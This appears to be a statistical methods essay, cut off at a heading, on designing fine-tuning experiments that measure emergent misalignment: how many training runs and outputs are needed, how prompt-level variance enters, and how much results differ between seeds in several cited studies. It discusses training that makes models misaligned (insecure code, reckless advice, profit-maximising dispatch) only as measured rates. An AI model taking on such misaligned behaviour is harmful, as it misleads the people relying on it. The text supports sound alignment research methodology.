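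The second interval is so wide because the error term is itself estimated from only two runs per arm. The t-test allows for this by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the degrees of freedom. For two arms with two runs each, the multiplier is 4.30. In the 20% example with 1,000 outputs per run, a 95% interval for the difference would then typically extend 22 percentage points to either side of the estimate. With five runs per arm, it would extend about 7.5 points, and with ten, about 4.8.

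### How many runs per arm

Turning the variance formula around gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the version for yes-or-no outcomes. In the notation used here, it is

R = (z₁ + z₂)² × [2τ² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]/Δ²

The rates in the two arms are p₁ and p₂, and Δ is the difference between them. z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is 7.85. The terms p(1 − p) approximate the within-run variances and exceed them by only τ².

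Suppose the group wants to detect an increase from 20% to 30%, with a standard deviation of five points between runs and 1,000 outputs per run. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.005 + 0.00037)/0.01 = 4.2 runs per arm. But it assumes a normal distribution, which makes it too optimistic when there are few units. Rutterford and colleagues describe a correction that adds one unit per arm, giving 5.2, which rounds up to six. A direct calculation for the t-test gives the same answer, since five runs per arm have about 76% power and six have about 85%.

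Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. To detect an increase from 20% to 24%, the group needs 43 runs per arm with 100 outputs per run, 28 with 1,000, and 26 with 100,000. Increasing the outputs per run from 100 to 1,000 therefore saves 15 runs per arm, while a further increase to 100,000 saves only two.

If the runs differed by only 0.5 points, the same formula would give three runs per arm as the number needed to detect the four-point difference. The one-unit correction is slightly too small with so few runs, because three runs per arm give about 74% power. Four give more than 90%.

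The formula is less useful when the number of runs is fixed. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, showed that each arm of a trial must have more clusters than ρ times the sample size that would be enough if everyone in the arm were independent. Otherwise, no number of people per cluster will reach the desired power.

A trial of support workers for new mothers was intended to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%. Detecting that increase with 80% power would have required 385 mothers per arm if their outcomes were independent, but the mothers were grouped under 40 teams of midwives, or 20 per arm. The number of teams per arm must exceed 385 times the intraclass correlation. With a correlation of 0.005, that product is about two, so 20 teams with 22 mothers each are enough. With a correlation of 0.07, at the top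 of the range from similar trials, the product is 27, so 20 teams per arm can't detect a ten-point increase with 80% power, however many mothers take part. The smallest increase they can detect at that power is about 12 points.

When the number of training runs is fixed, sampling more outputs can raise power only up to a limit. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, then even with unlimited outputs, the smallest difference that a t-test can detect with 80% power is about 15 points with three runs per arm, 10 with five, 6.6 with ten and 4.5 with twenty. With five runs per arm, the chance of detecting a four-point difference is at most about 20%.

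All these calculations need a value for τ² or ρ before the experiment starts, and the guess may be wrong. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, calculated the resulting loss of power for trials planned with 80% power and an assumed correlation of 0.005. If the true correlation was 0.01, power fell to 71% with five clusters per arm, but only to 78% with twenty. A plan with many runs and modest numbers of outputs is therefore safer than one with few runs and many outputs, even when both have the same calculated power. Pilot data only partly reduce the risk of a bad guess. Guittet and colleagues mention a trial in which the estimated correlation was 0.012 partway through and 0.031 at the end.

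### How many outputs per run

Since runs cost much more than outputs, the cheapest design isn't the one with the most runs. Let C be the cost of a training run, c the cost of an output and T the budget for one arm. Each run with its outputs costs C + cn, so the group can afford R = T/(C + cn) runs. Putting this into the variance formula gives

Var(arm mean) = (τ² + σ²/n)(C + cn)/T

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them don't depend on n. The other two are τ²cn, which grows with n, and σ²C/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and solving for n gives the optimal number of outputs per run:

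n* = √[(C/c) × (σ²/τ²)]

Rutterford and colleagues give the same result for the number of patients per cluster. The result doesn't depend on the budget, so a group with more money should train more runs and keep the number of outputs per run the same.

At Thinking Machines' prices for Qwen3.8-27B, a training run on 6,000 examples costs as much as sampling about 5,900 outputs. In the 20% example, the ratio of within-run to between-run variance is 0.1575/0.0025 = 63, so n* is √(5,900 × 63), or about 610. For GPT-4.1, where a run costs as much as 16,700 outputs, n* is about 1,030. If judging doubled the cost of each output, n* for Qwen would fall to about 430. If the standard deviation between runs were only 0.5 points, n* for Qwen would rise to about 6,100.

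The table shows what $100 per arm buys in the Qwen example, leaving out the judge's fees.

| Runs | Outputs per run | Standard error of the arm's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,700 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 6,000 | 2.2 points |
| 9 | 750 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 89 | 2.1 points |

Drawing half or twice the optimal number of outputs, n, raises the variance by only about 4% for the same budget, so a rough guess at τ² is enough to choose n. Outputs take up about 9% of the budget in the optimal design but about 90% in the experiment with one run, where they barely improve the estimate.

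The formula minimises the true variance but does not account for how well the group can estimate that variance from its data. When the budget allows only two or three runs, the t-test's multipliers are large, which is a reason to draw fewer outputs than n* if that leaves enough budget for another run.

The calculation also helps decide how to spend a last ten dollars when each arm has one run and 1,000 outputs. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, the standard error of the difference between arms is 7.3 points, not the 1.8 that the output-level formula gives. Spending the ten dollars on more outputs, split between the arms, lowers it to 7.1. Spending it on one more run in one arm, plus $1.68 for that run's 1,000 outputs, lowers it to 6.3 and gives the group its first estimate of the between-run variance, τ².

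### Prompts as a second sampled factor

In most studies, outputs share prompts as well as runs, and outputs that answer the same prompt are also correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The variance of a model's average score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of each answer. Drawing K answers per question divides only the second part by K.

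In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can never reduce the variance by more than two thirds, while adding questions has no such limit.

The design effect works for prompts just as it does for runs. Suppose in the 20% example that a run's misalignment rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. This variation accounts for 0.0225 of the within-run variance of 0.1575, or one seventh. Twenty outputs from one prompt then have a design effect of 1 + 19/7 = 3.7, so they are worth about 5.4 outputs from different prompts. However many outputs one prompt produces, they are never worth more than seven outputs from different prompts. A sample of 1,000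 outputs, 20 from each of 50 prompts, estimates the run's overall rate about as well as 270 outputs from 270 prompts.

Data from language models also show that repeats can add little. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

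Miller advises against using temperature 0 instead of repeated samples to remove the randomness of answers. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions and its probability of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer, so each question scores either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce that variance. Temperature 0 may also shift the average score, so that the researcher is measuring a different behaviour.

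A comparison between two fine-tuned arms has to allow for runs and prompts together. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive the error terms for psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of words, faces or other stimuli. One of their designs matches a fine-tuning experiment: each person belongs to one condition, but everyone sees the same stimuli. With runs as the people and prompts as the stimuli, m prompts and k outputs per prompt from each run, the variance of the difference between the arms is

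Var(difference) = 2τ²/R + ω²/m + 2γ²/(Rm) + 2σₑ²/(Rmk)

The second term contains ω², the variance across prompts in the treatment's effect. For example, harmful training might raise misalignment by 30 points on one prompt and not at all on another. The third term contains γ², the variance from how particular runs respond to particular prompts. The last term contains σₑ², the randomness that remains once the run and the prompt are fixed. Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only this last term. The formula omits differences in how much misalignment the prompts provoke in general, because both arms answer the same prompts and those differences cancel.

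As an example, an experiment has five runs per arm, 50 prompts and 20 outputs per prompt from each run. The standard deviation between runs is five points, the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, γ² is zero for simplicity, and σₑ² is 0.135. The standard error of the difference between arms is then 3.9 points. Ten times as many outputs per prompt would reduce it only to 3.8. With the original total number of outputs, using 100 prompts with ten outputs each would reduce it to 3.6, and doubling the number of runs, with ten outputs per prompt from each, would reduce it to 3.2.

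Judd and colleagues' rules of thumb fit these numbers. Adding units usually helps most in the smaller sample or in the factor that varies more. Other things being equal, adding units helps more when the factor is split between the conditions, as runs are, than when it appears in both, as prompts do. Using the same prompts in both conditions cancels part of the variation among prompts but none of the variation among runs.

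The number of prompts also limits precision. In this example, as long as the group used the same 50 prompts, the standard error couldn't fall below √(0.0225/50), or 2.1 points, even with unlimited runs. Judd and colleagues note that with few stimuli, power can level off far below 100% no matter how many participants are added, although many psychologists expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power.

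A group can leave ω²/m out of its error bars if it wants to draw conclusions only about the 50 prompts. This is reasonable for a fixed set of safety tests that a model has to pass. But the group can't then use the smaller error bars to support a claim that harmful medical training makes models misaligned in general.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles the prompt level automatically by implementing Miller's methods and computing error bars that account for repeated outputs from the same item. Miller's formulas treat the two models as fixed and estimate which would score higher on new questions, which suits someone choosing between two finished models. They contain no term for runs. If a group with one run per arm uses them to measure the effect of its training data, it corrects for the 50 prompts but leaves out 2τ²/R, the largest part of the variance in the 20% example.

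When prompts are easy to write, an experiment can use more of them without sampling more outputs. Judd and colleagues describe designs that divide the participants into groups and give each group its own stimuli. Similarly, a fine-tuning experiment could give each pair of runs, one from each arm, its own set of 50 prompts. Five pairs would then cover 250 prompts with the same number of outputs as before, and the standard error in the example would fall from 3.9 points to 3.4.

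## How much misalignment results differ between runs

The number of training runs an experiment needs depends mainly on τ, the standard deviation of the true misalignment rate between runs of one recipe. The worked examples above used a τ of 5 or 0.5 percentage points. Several alignment papers from 2025 and 2026 include results from repeated runs of the same recipe, which give a rough idea of how large τ really is. The definition of a replicate differs between these papers.

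### Twelve open models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million model responses. In their main experiment, they trained each of twelve open models separately on insecure and secure code, using two seeds (100 and 200) for each type of code, for 48 training runs in total.

The prompts are the starts of sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model produced 720 completions. A score of 10 means that a completion is fully aligned. For each seed, Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the insecure-code model's average score from the secure-code model's. They tested this gap with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, and used individual outputs as the data points. They called emergent misalignment consistent if a model had a significant gap with both seeds.

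| Model | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < .001) | +4.42 (p < .001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < .001) | +1.21 (p < .001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = .051) | +2.06 (p < .001) | Seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = .205) | +2.29 (p = .010) | Seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = .192) | +1.00 (p < .001) | Seed 200 only |
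| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (p = .287) | +0.18 (p = .387) | Neither |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | +0.29 (p = .289) | +0.24 (p = .376) | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 (p = .274) | +0.28 (p = .265) | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.11 (p = .732) | +0.35 (p = .299) | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 (p = .151) | −0.48 (p = .653) | Neither |
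| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07 (p = .853) | Missing | Not classified |

A group that had trained Llama-3.1-70B only with seed 100 would have reported no significant effect, while a group that had used only seed 200 would have reported a gap twice as large, with a p-value below .001. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the gap changed sign between seeds. With seed 200 alone, the output-level test would have supported the claim that training on insecure code makes this model better aligned than training on secure code.

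Among the eleven models with two results, the gaps from the two seeds differ by 0.04 to 1.36 points, with a median difference of 0.66. These differences are large relative to the effects under study, since the gap averaged over both seeds exceeds one point in only four models.

Some of this variation comes from sampling outputs rather than from training. Schreiber and Goldstein left completions labelled as code out of the alignment scores, which must have removed most of the data for some models. The p-value of .205 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base implies a standard error of about one point on the 0-to-10 scale. With 720 outputs per model, the standard error couldn't exceed 0.26, so at least one of the two models compared must have had fewer than 50 scored outputs. The difference between that model's two seeds could easily be sampling noise.

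The same explanation doesn't work well for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its p-values imply standard errors of less than 0.2 points, and its two gaps differ by nearly three standard errors. This suggests that the seeds changed the training and not only the sampling. Schreiber and Goldstein don't specify whether the seeds set the adapter's random initial weights, the order of the examples or both.

The omission also leaves open whether the models' results are independent. All five models with a significant effect had a larger gap with seed 200. This could be a coincidence, since five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen. But if the seed also fixed the order of the training examples, all twelve models may have been trained on them in the same two orders, and an order that happened to increase misalignment would have affected many models at once.

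Schreiber and Goldstein checked their classification in several ways. Comparing the share of misaligned outputs instead of average scores did not change the result for any of the 23 combinations of model and seed. Correcting for multiple hypothesis tests reduced the number of significant combinations from seven to six using average scores, or to five using the share of misaligned outputs, but the same two models were still classified as consistent. All of these checks reuse the same fine-tuned models, so they can't show what results a third seed would have produced.

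### Conclusions that changed with the seed

The two seeds also gave different results on when to stop training to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training, found the last one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint was step 24 with seed 100, when the model had learned 96.6% of the task, and step 12 with seed 200, when it had learned 75.1%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds.

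They report that early stopping avoids emergent misalignment in five of seven combinations of model and seed (71%) while keeping at least 90% of task performance. The seven combinations cover only five models.

Results were less consistent between seeds on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell significantly with both seeds in four models and with only one seed in five others. Qwen3-235B was among those five, although it was one of the two models with consistent misalignment on the main benchmark.

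Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish two ways in which models lose truthfulness. In "Solve-Then-Generalize" learning, a model masters insecure coding first and becomes untruthful only with further training. In "Generalize-First" learning, both changes happen together, so early stopping can't separate them. They found the second pattern in two runs, one of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and one of Llama-3.1-70B. Each of those models followed the first pattern with its other seed:

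| Model | Seed | Last step before truthfulness fell | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 32 | 93.2% |

Schreiber and Goldstein do not settle what determines which pattern a model shows. For these two models, changing the seed was enough to switch between the patterns. With only one run per model, researchers would have attributed the difference to the models.

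A comparison between two kinds of training data is even more sensitive to the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned the twelve models on reckless medical advice to see whether the same models became untruthful as after code training. Ten of the twelve had the same outcome both times. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this vulnerability may be a stable property of a model, but the association was not statistically significant (p = .072).

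The seven models counted as affected by code training are the seven whose truthfulness fell significantly with seed 200. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which had a significant drop only with seed 100, are counted as unaffected. If the models are classified by seed 100 instead, the code and medical results agree for five models rather than ten, which is fewer than the six that coin tosses would produce on average. The evidence for a stable vulnerability therefore depends on which of the two code runs is used to classify the models.

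Schreiber and Goldstein's work on GPT-4o has a different weakness. When they fine-tuned the model again with a learning rate of 0.03 times the default, the gap between insecure and secure training shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ from a test on outputs, but report no second seed for GPT-4o. The 1.82-point fall is larger than any difference between seeds in the open models, which makes a real effect of the learning rate plausible and supports the claim better than the p-value does.

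Seed effects of this kind also occur without training on insecure code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports one setting in which the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

### A single model per condition

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested alignment midtraining on several base models in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using up to a billion tokens of midtraining. Alignment midtraining continues a model's pretraining on documents about how an AI should behave, before the model learns to follow instructions. Its advocates hope that this will shape how the model generalises from later training. Baines and colleagues chose to cover more settings rather than repeat each one, so they used one seed for most combinations.

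In the main setting, a model assigns crews to shipping jobs in an invented world. One set of midtraining documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, another describes dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control set contains unrelated text. After instruction training, each model gets a final round of fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous version of these examples, following the charter and maximising profit always lead to the same choice of crew. In the test jobs, they lead to different choices.

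After midtraining on the charter and ambiguous fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of decisions. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, the rate was 13%. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions by one model, so the sampling error is well under one percentage point if the decisions are independent. Baines and colleagues warn that some responses contain two decisions, which are not independent.

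Most of their results use a single model because, they write, testing a model on many episodes is "relatively cheap compared to re-training models". They did repeat the final fine-tuning stage five times, starting from Gemma 3 12B models with 16 million tokens of midtraining. They show the outcomes in a figure but don't estimate the between-run variance.

Repeating only the final stage supports narrower claims than repeating every stage. The five sets of fine-tuned models share the same midtraining and instruction training, including any random variation from those stages. They are replicates for a claim about the final fine-tuning data, such as how including 2% conflicting examples affects this midtrained model. For a claim about midtraining, five fine-tuned copies of one midtrained model are five measurements of a single experimental unit, because the treatment was applied before the copies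 were made.

The control models also help show how much results vary between runs. Baines and colleagues midtrained four control versions of Gemma 3 12B and four of Gemma 3 27B on different amounts of unrelated text. These are not exact replicates, but there is little reason to expect the amount of text to change how often a model follows a charter it has never read about. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the charter, in order of increasing midtraining.

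| Final fine-tuning data | Four Gemma 3 12B controls | Four Gemma 3 27B controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 21, 29, 18, 22 | 40, 32, 26, 43 |
| 2% of examples favour the charter | 70, 73, 73, 65 | 79, 83, 84, 85 |
| 2% of examples favour profit | 9, 8, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 6, 10 |
| All examples favour the charter | 97, 95, 97, 98 | 97, 97, 97, 96 |

The controls varied most when the training examples were ambiguous and left the model's choice open. The standard deviation among them was 4.7 percentage points for the 12B model and 7.7 for the 27B model. Sampling error from 3,000 decisions accounts for less than one point of this. The 27B model's rates fell and then rose as the amount of text increased, so a steady effect of the amount of text doesn't explain the variation either. When all the examples favoured the charter, the controls agreed to within three points.

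These figures help separate strong results from weak ones. The collapse from 90% to 13% is far larger than any spread among the controls. It also recurred in many conditions, although each had only one run. With 2% of examples favouring profit, every charter-midtrained version of Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 17% of decisions or fewer.

Smaller differences are less reliable. At the lowest amount of midtraining, the charter-midtrained Gemma 3 27B followed the charter in 48% of decisions and its control in 40%. With an output-level standard error of about 1.3 points, this 8-point difference would be highly significant, but the controls alone range from 26% to 43%, a spread of 17 points. At the highest amount of midtraining, the difference is 32 points, nearly twice that spread.

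After midtraining on profit documents, GLM-4.5-Air gave unreadable answers 1% of the time with ambiguous fine-tuning, but 38% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, as its midtraining had. This looks like a run that went wrong, though the recipe may really have this effect.

The same profit-midtrained model was also the only one in which Baines and colleagues saw substantial resistance to 2% of conflicting examples. It still chose profit in 46% of decisions and the charter in 38%. They could not check whether this resistance grows with more midtraining, because they ran the billion-token version only for the charter. Repeating the profit run at its existing size would take less compute than a larger run, and would be a first check on whether the resistance comes from the training recipe or from that particular run.

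### Three runs that mostly agreed

Misalignment rates don't always differ much between seeds. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on reckless financial advice three times and drew 700 outputs from each model. The misalignment rate over all three was 27.7%. The model whose training recipe Nadaf followed, published by other researchers, scored 27.9% on the same test.

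Nadaf then repeated the fine-tuning while removing a "persona subspace" from the model's activations, the numbers it passes between layers. This subspace is a small set of directions along which activations differ depending on whether the speaker of the same text is described as reckless or careful. Nadaf found no misaligned answers among 2,100 outputs from three runs. With three runs in each condition, the fall from 27.7% to zero is hard to attribute to one unusual run.

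As a control, Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size, which left the rate at 27.5%. All three control runs used the same random subspace, so, as Nadaf points out, the seeds repeat the fine-tuning but not the choice of subspace. Showing that random subspaces in general have no effect would require testing several, even if each needed only one training run.

Nadaf used the prompt as the unit of inference because outputs from the same prompt are correlated. Each run produced 50 outputs for each of eight standard questions and four for each of 75 other prompts. The 95% interval for the 27.7% rate, 21.3% to 34.6%, comes from resampling these 83 prompts, so it describes how the rate might change with other prompts from the same pool. It does not separately account for variation between runs, and it would be about as wide if all 2,100 outputs had come from one model.

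Averaging by prompt also changes the estimate. The misalignment rate is 27.7% when every prompt has equal weight, but 23.0% when every output does, because the eight standard questions then make up more than half of the data. This difference of almost five points arises without any retraining, so comparing misalignment rates from two papers is a poor way to estimate how much runs differ, unless both papers used the same prompts and averaging.

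Nadaf reports separate rates for each seed in another experiment, which used insecure code and an "educational" dataset that presents the same code as material for a security course. Each rate in the table comes from 400 outputs, 50 for each of the eight standard questions.

| Training data | Step | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 180 | 4.25% | 1.75% | 2.75% |
| Insecure code | 375 | 5.25% | 4.25% | 2.25% |
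| Educational code | 180 | 6.25% | 7.25% | 4.50% |
| Educational code | 375 | 6.00% | 8.00% | 7.75% |

At step 375, the end of training, the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 percentage points for insecure code and 1.1 for educational code. If all runs had the same true rate, sampling 400 outputs would alone produce standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.3 points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves an estimated τ of about 1.2 points for insecure code and zero for educational code.

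Three runs are too few to establish that τ is this small. If the runs' rates are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation of 1.5 points has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 9.6 points. The low rates also leave less room for variation in absolute terms. The spread is only one or two points, but the highest insecure-code rate is more than twice the lowest.

The choice of unit affects the comparison between the two datasets. In Betley and colleagues' original experiments, the educational framing largely prevented emergent misalignment. In these runs, the educational models had the higher misalignment rate with every seed at both steps. A t-test on the six final rates gives a difference of 3.3 points and a p-value of about 0.04. The rates at step 180 add no replicates, because they come from earlier checkpoints of the same runs.

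Nadaf's prompt-based intervals are much wider. For insecure code with seed 0, the interval around the 5.25% rate runs from 0 to 15.25%. One of the eight questions dominates the misaligned answers in every arm, so the result depends heavily on whether that question is in the sample. Nadaf concludes that the judged rates don't separate the two datasets, which is compatible with the t-test. Further runs on these eight questions would probably show the same reversal, but eight questions are too few to establish that it holds more widely.

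In the studies that report rates, standard deviations between runs seem to range from about one percentage point, for Nadaf's code models, to almost eight, for the Gemma 3 27B controls. The five points assumed in the worked examples is within this range, but no single value would suit every recipe. The half-point case looks optimistic for behaviours with rates well away from 0% and 100%, unless a group has evidence from its own recipe to support it.

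### Reinforcement learning

Runs may differ even more under reinforcement learning, as Wang and colleagues' collapsed o3-mini run suggests. Replication also takes more computing time. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to write code in an invented version of Python. Each of the 64 training steps took 77 to 82 minutes on eight H200 processors, so one run lasted about three and a half days.

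Baines and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the shipping task, using versions of Gemma 4 26B-A4B with charter or control midtraining. Without written reasoning, the two versions differed by only 8% in how often they followed the charter, compared with 34% after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that the choice of training method greatly changes the effect of midtraining. The control models in their supervised experiments varied by up to 17 points, although those were different base models. If reinforcement learning runs vary as much, we can't tell from one run per arm whether the remaining 8% comes from midtraining or chance. Only more runs could settle that, and they are the hardest to get because training takes so long.

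### What papers report about their runs

Current papers differ considerably in how they disclose their training runs. Baines and colleagues state in their main results table that each entry is based on 3,000 decisions and one training seed. For their coding experiments, they explain that the 95% confidence intervals come from evaluating a single trained model per condition. Readers can therefore tell that the intervals exclude variation between runs, but in a talk or summary without that explanation, the intervals could easily be mistaken for uncertainty about the training method.

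Schreiber and Goldstein publish the gap and p-value for each seed, so readers can reanalyse their data with runs as the units. An average over the two seeds would have hidden the sign change in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and shown an effect of almost exactly zero. Their summary result, that two of twelve models show consistent misalignment, is harder to interpret because it depends on how many seeds they used. A model must show a significant result with every seed, so each added seed makes the test stricter. A model with a 70% chance of a significant result in any one run would pass 49% of the time with two seeds and 17% of the time with five.

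Their paper also uses a different unit for each question. The tests of misalignment treat outputs as data points, the early-stopping percentages count combinations of model and seed, and the correlation between model size and misalignment has one data point per model. The correlation's unit is sound for a claim about models. The tests on outputs are the problem, because their results determine which models count as misaligned.

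Nadaf's paper contains 93,010 judged outputs from 59 fine-tuned models, an average of about 1,600 per model. The number of runs varies between comparisons. In an experiment on whether spreading bad data over several subjects makes misalignment worse, Nadaf trained the four-subject mixture three times, each two-subject mixture twice and each single-subject model once. Extra runs of the mixture can remove only part of the noise in this comparison, because each single-subject result still has all the random variation of a single run.

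Some of the most surprising results in this literature also come from single runs. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, with one seed per arm. The 27-point difference is several times the spreads estimated above, so it may well replicate.

The final table compares the main experiments. Its last column describes observed results, which include sampling noise as well as real differences between runs.

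| Experiment | Runs per arm | Outputs per run | Unit behind the error bars or tests | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, open models trained on code | 2 | 720, fewer after exclusions | Output | Gaps differ by 0.04 to 1.36 points on a 10-point scale |
| Baines and colleagues, main shipping experiments | 1 | 3,000 decisions | No intervals in the main results table | No exact replicates; similar controls range from 18% to 29% (12B) and 26% to 43% (27B) |
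| Baines and colleagues, repeated final fine-tuning | 5, from shared midtrained models | Not stated with the result | Not stated with the result | Shown in a figure, with no variance estimate |
| Nadaf, financial advice | 3 | 700 | Prompt | Pooled rate of 27.7%; zero in all three runs without the persona subspace |
| Nadaf, insecure and educational code | 3 | 400 | Prompt | 2.25% to 5.25% for insecure code; 6% to 8% for educational code |

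## Why runs differ and which measures stay stable

Two runs of one recipe usually fit the same training examples about equally well, but they can behave differently on inputs that don't resemble those examples. Many behaviours on such inputs are compatible with the training data, and small chance differences in training determine which one a run learns. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

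Alignment experiments mostly measure behaviour on those other inputs. In the invented experiment, all 6,000 training examples are medical questions with subtly wrong answers. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine and one that gives bad advice about everything both fit these examples. Their training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the training responses, could be almost the same. But on the 50 non-medical prompts, the first model would score close to the control and the second far above it. If the group had instead measured how often its models give wrong medical advice, its runs would probably have agreed closely.

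The control models in Baines and colleagues' shipping task fit this account. Their results were nearly the same when every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, and varied most when the examples left the choice open.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration used BERT, a Google language model from an earlier generation. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

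McCoy and colleagues then tested for the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On these swaps, accuracy averaged 19% across the 100 runs and ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The runs had learned different rules that worked about equally well on ordinary examples.

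The runs differed on only some inputs outside the training distribution. Results were fairly consistent in five of the test's six main categories. Even in the sixth, no run got more than 4% right on sentences where a model had to notice a passive verb to avoid the shortcut. Runs can therefore agree on an unfamiliar input because they all make the same mistake.

McCoy and colleagues think the variation arises because training can end in many local minima, sets of weights from which no small change reduces the loss. If several minima fit the data equally well, the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. To reduce the variation, they suggested using models with stronger built-in biases toward some minima over others, or training data that cover more of the cases in which the rules disagree.

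Holding one source of randomness fixed may not remove most of the variation between runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) repeated an earlier experiment on image classifiers in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced the full disagreement between runs. Jordan found that this effect depends on how long training lasts, and fine-tuning a small adapter may be less sensitive. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that two runs with the same seed will match if their rounding errors differ.

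### Three seeds and five withdrawn conclusions

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to write their reasoning in Greek before answering. Accuracy on Greek questions barely changed, so for several weeks they treated the training data as the problem and built five more datasets. Late in the project, they checked for seed effects by retraining one configuration, changing only the seed.

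Each run fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using LoRA at rank 32, with one pass through 59,107 reasoning examples. The seed set the adapter's initial values and the data order. Each trained model answered the same 1,000 questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. The models always picked the most probable token, so sampling added no noise.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
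|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average scores span 7.7 points, which is larger than any difference Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting, whether from better data selection, a better dataset or a changed training schedule. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, at 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they had the resources to do.

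Noise in the test is unlikely to explain the spread. A benchmark of this size has a sampling error of about ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and three equally good models would differ as much as these did only about one time in 600.

The size of the between-run variation is much less certain. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true value were 2.3, a 6.3-point difference between two single runs would be nearly two standard deviations for a difference of that kind, and worth following up. If it were 27.7, the benchmark could not distinguish any of the recipes under study. Three runs were enough to show that the earlier comparisons were unreliable, but too few to give a dependable error bar for new ones.

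The same noise weakens findings of no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning and another on the same number chosen at random. They found scores of 69.5 and 69.0, respectively, and concluded that data selection does nothing. But each score comes from one run. If runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6.2, so the result is compatible with a true effect of ten points in either direction.

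### What stayed the same

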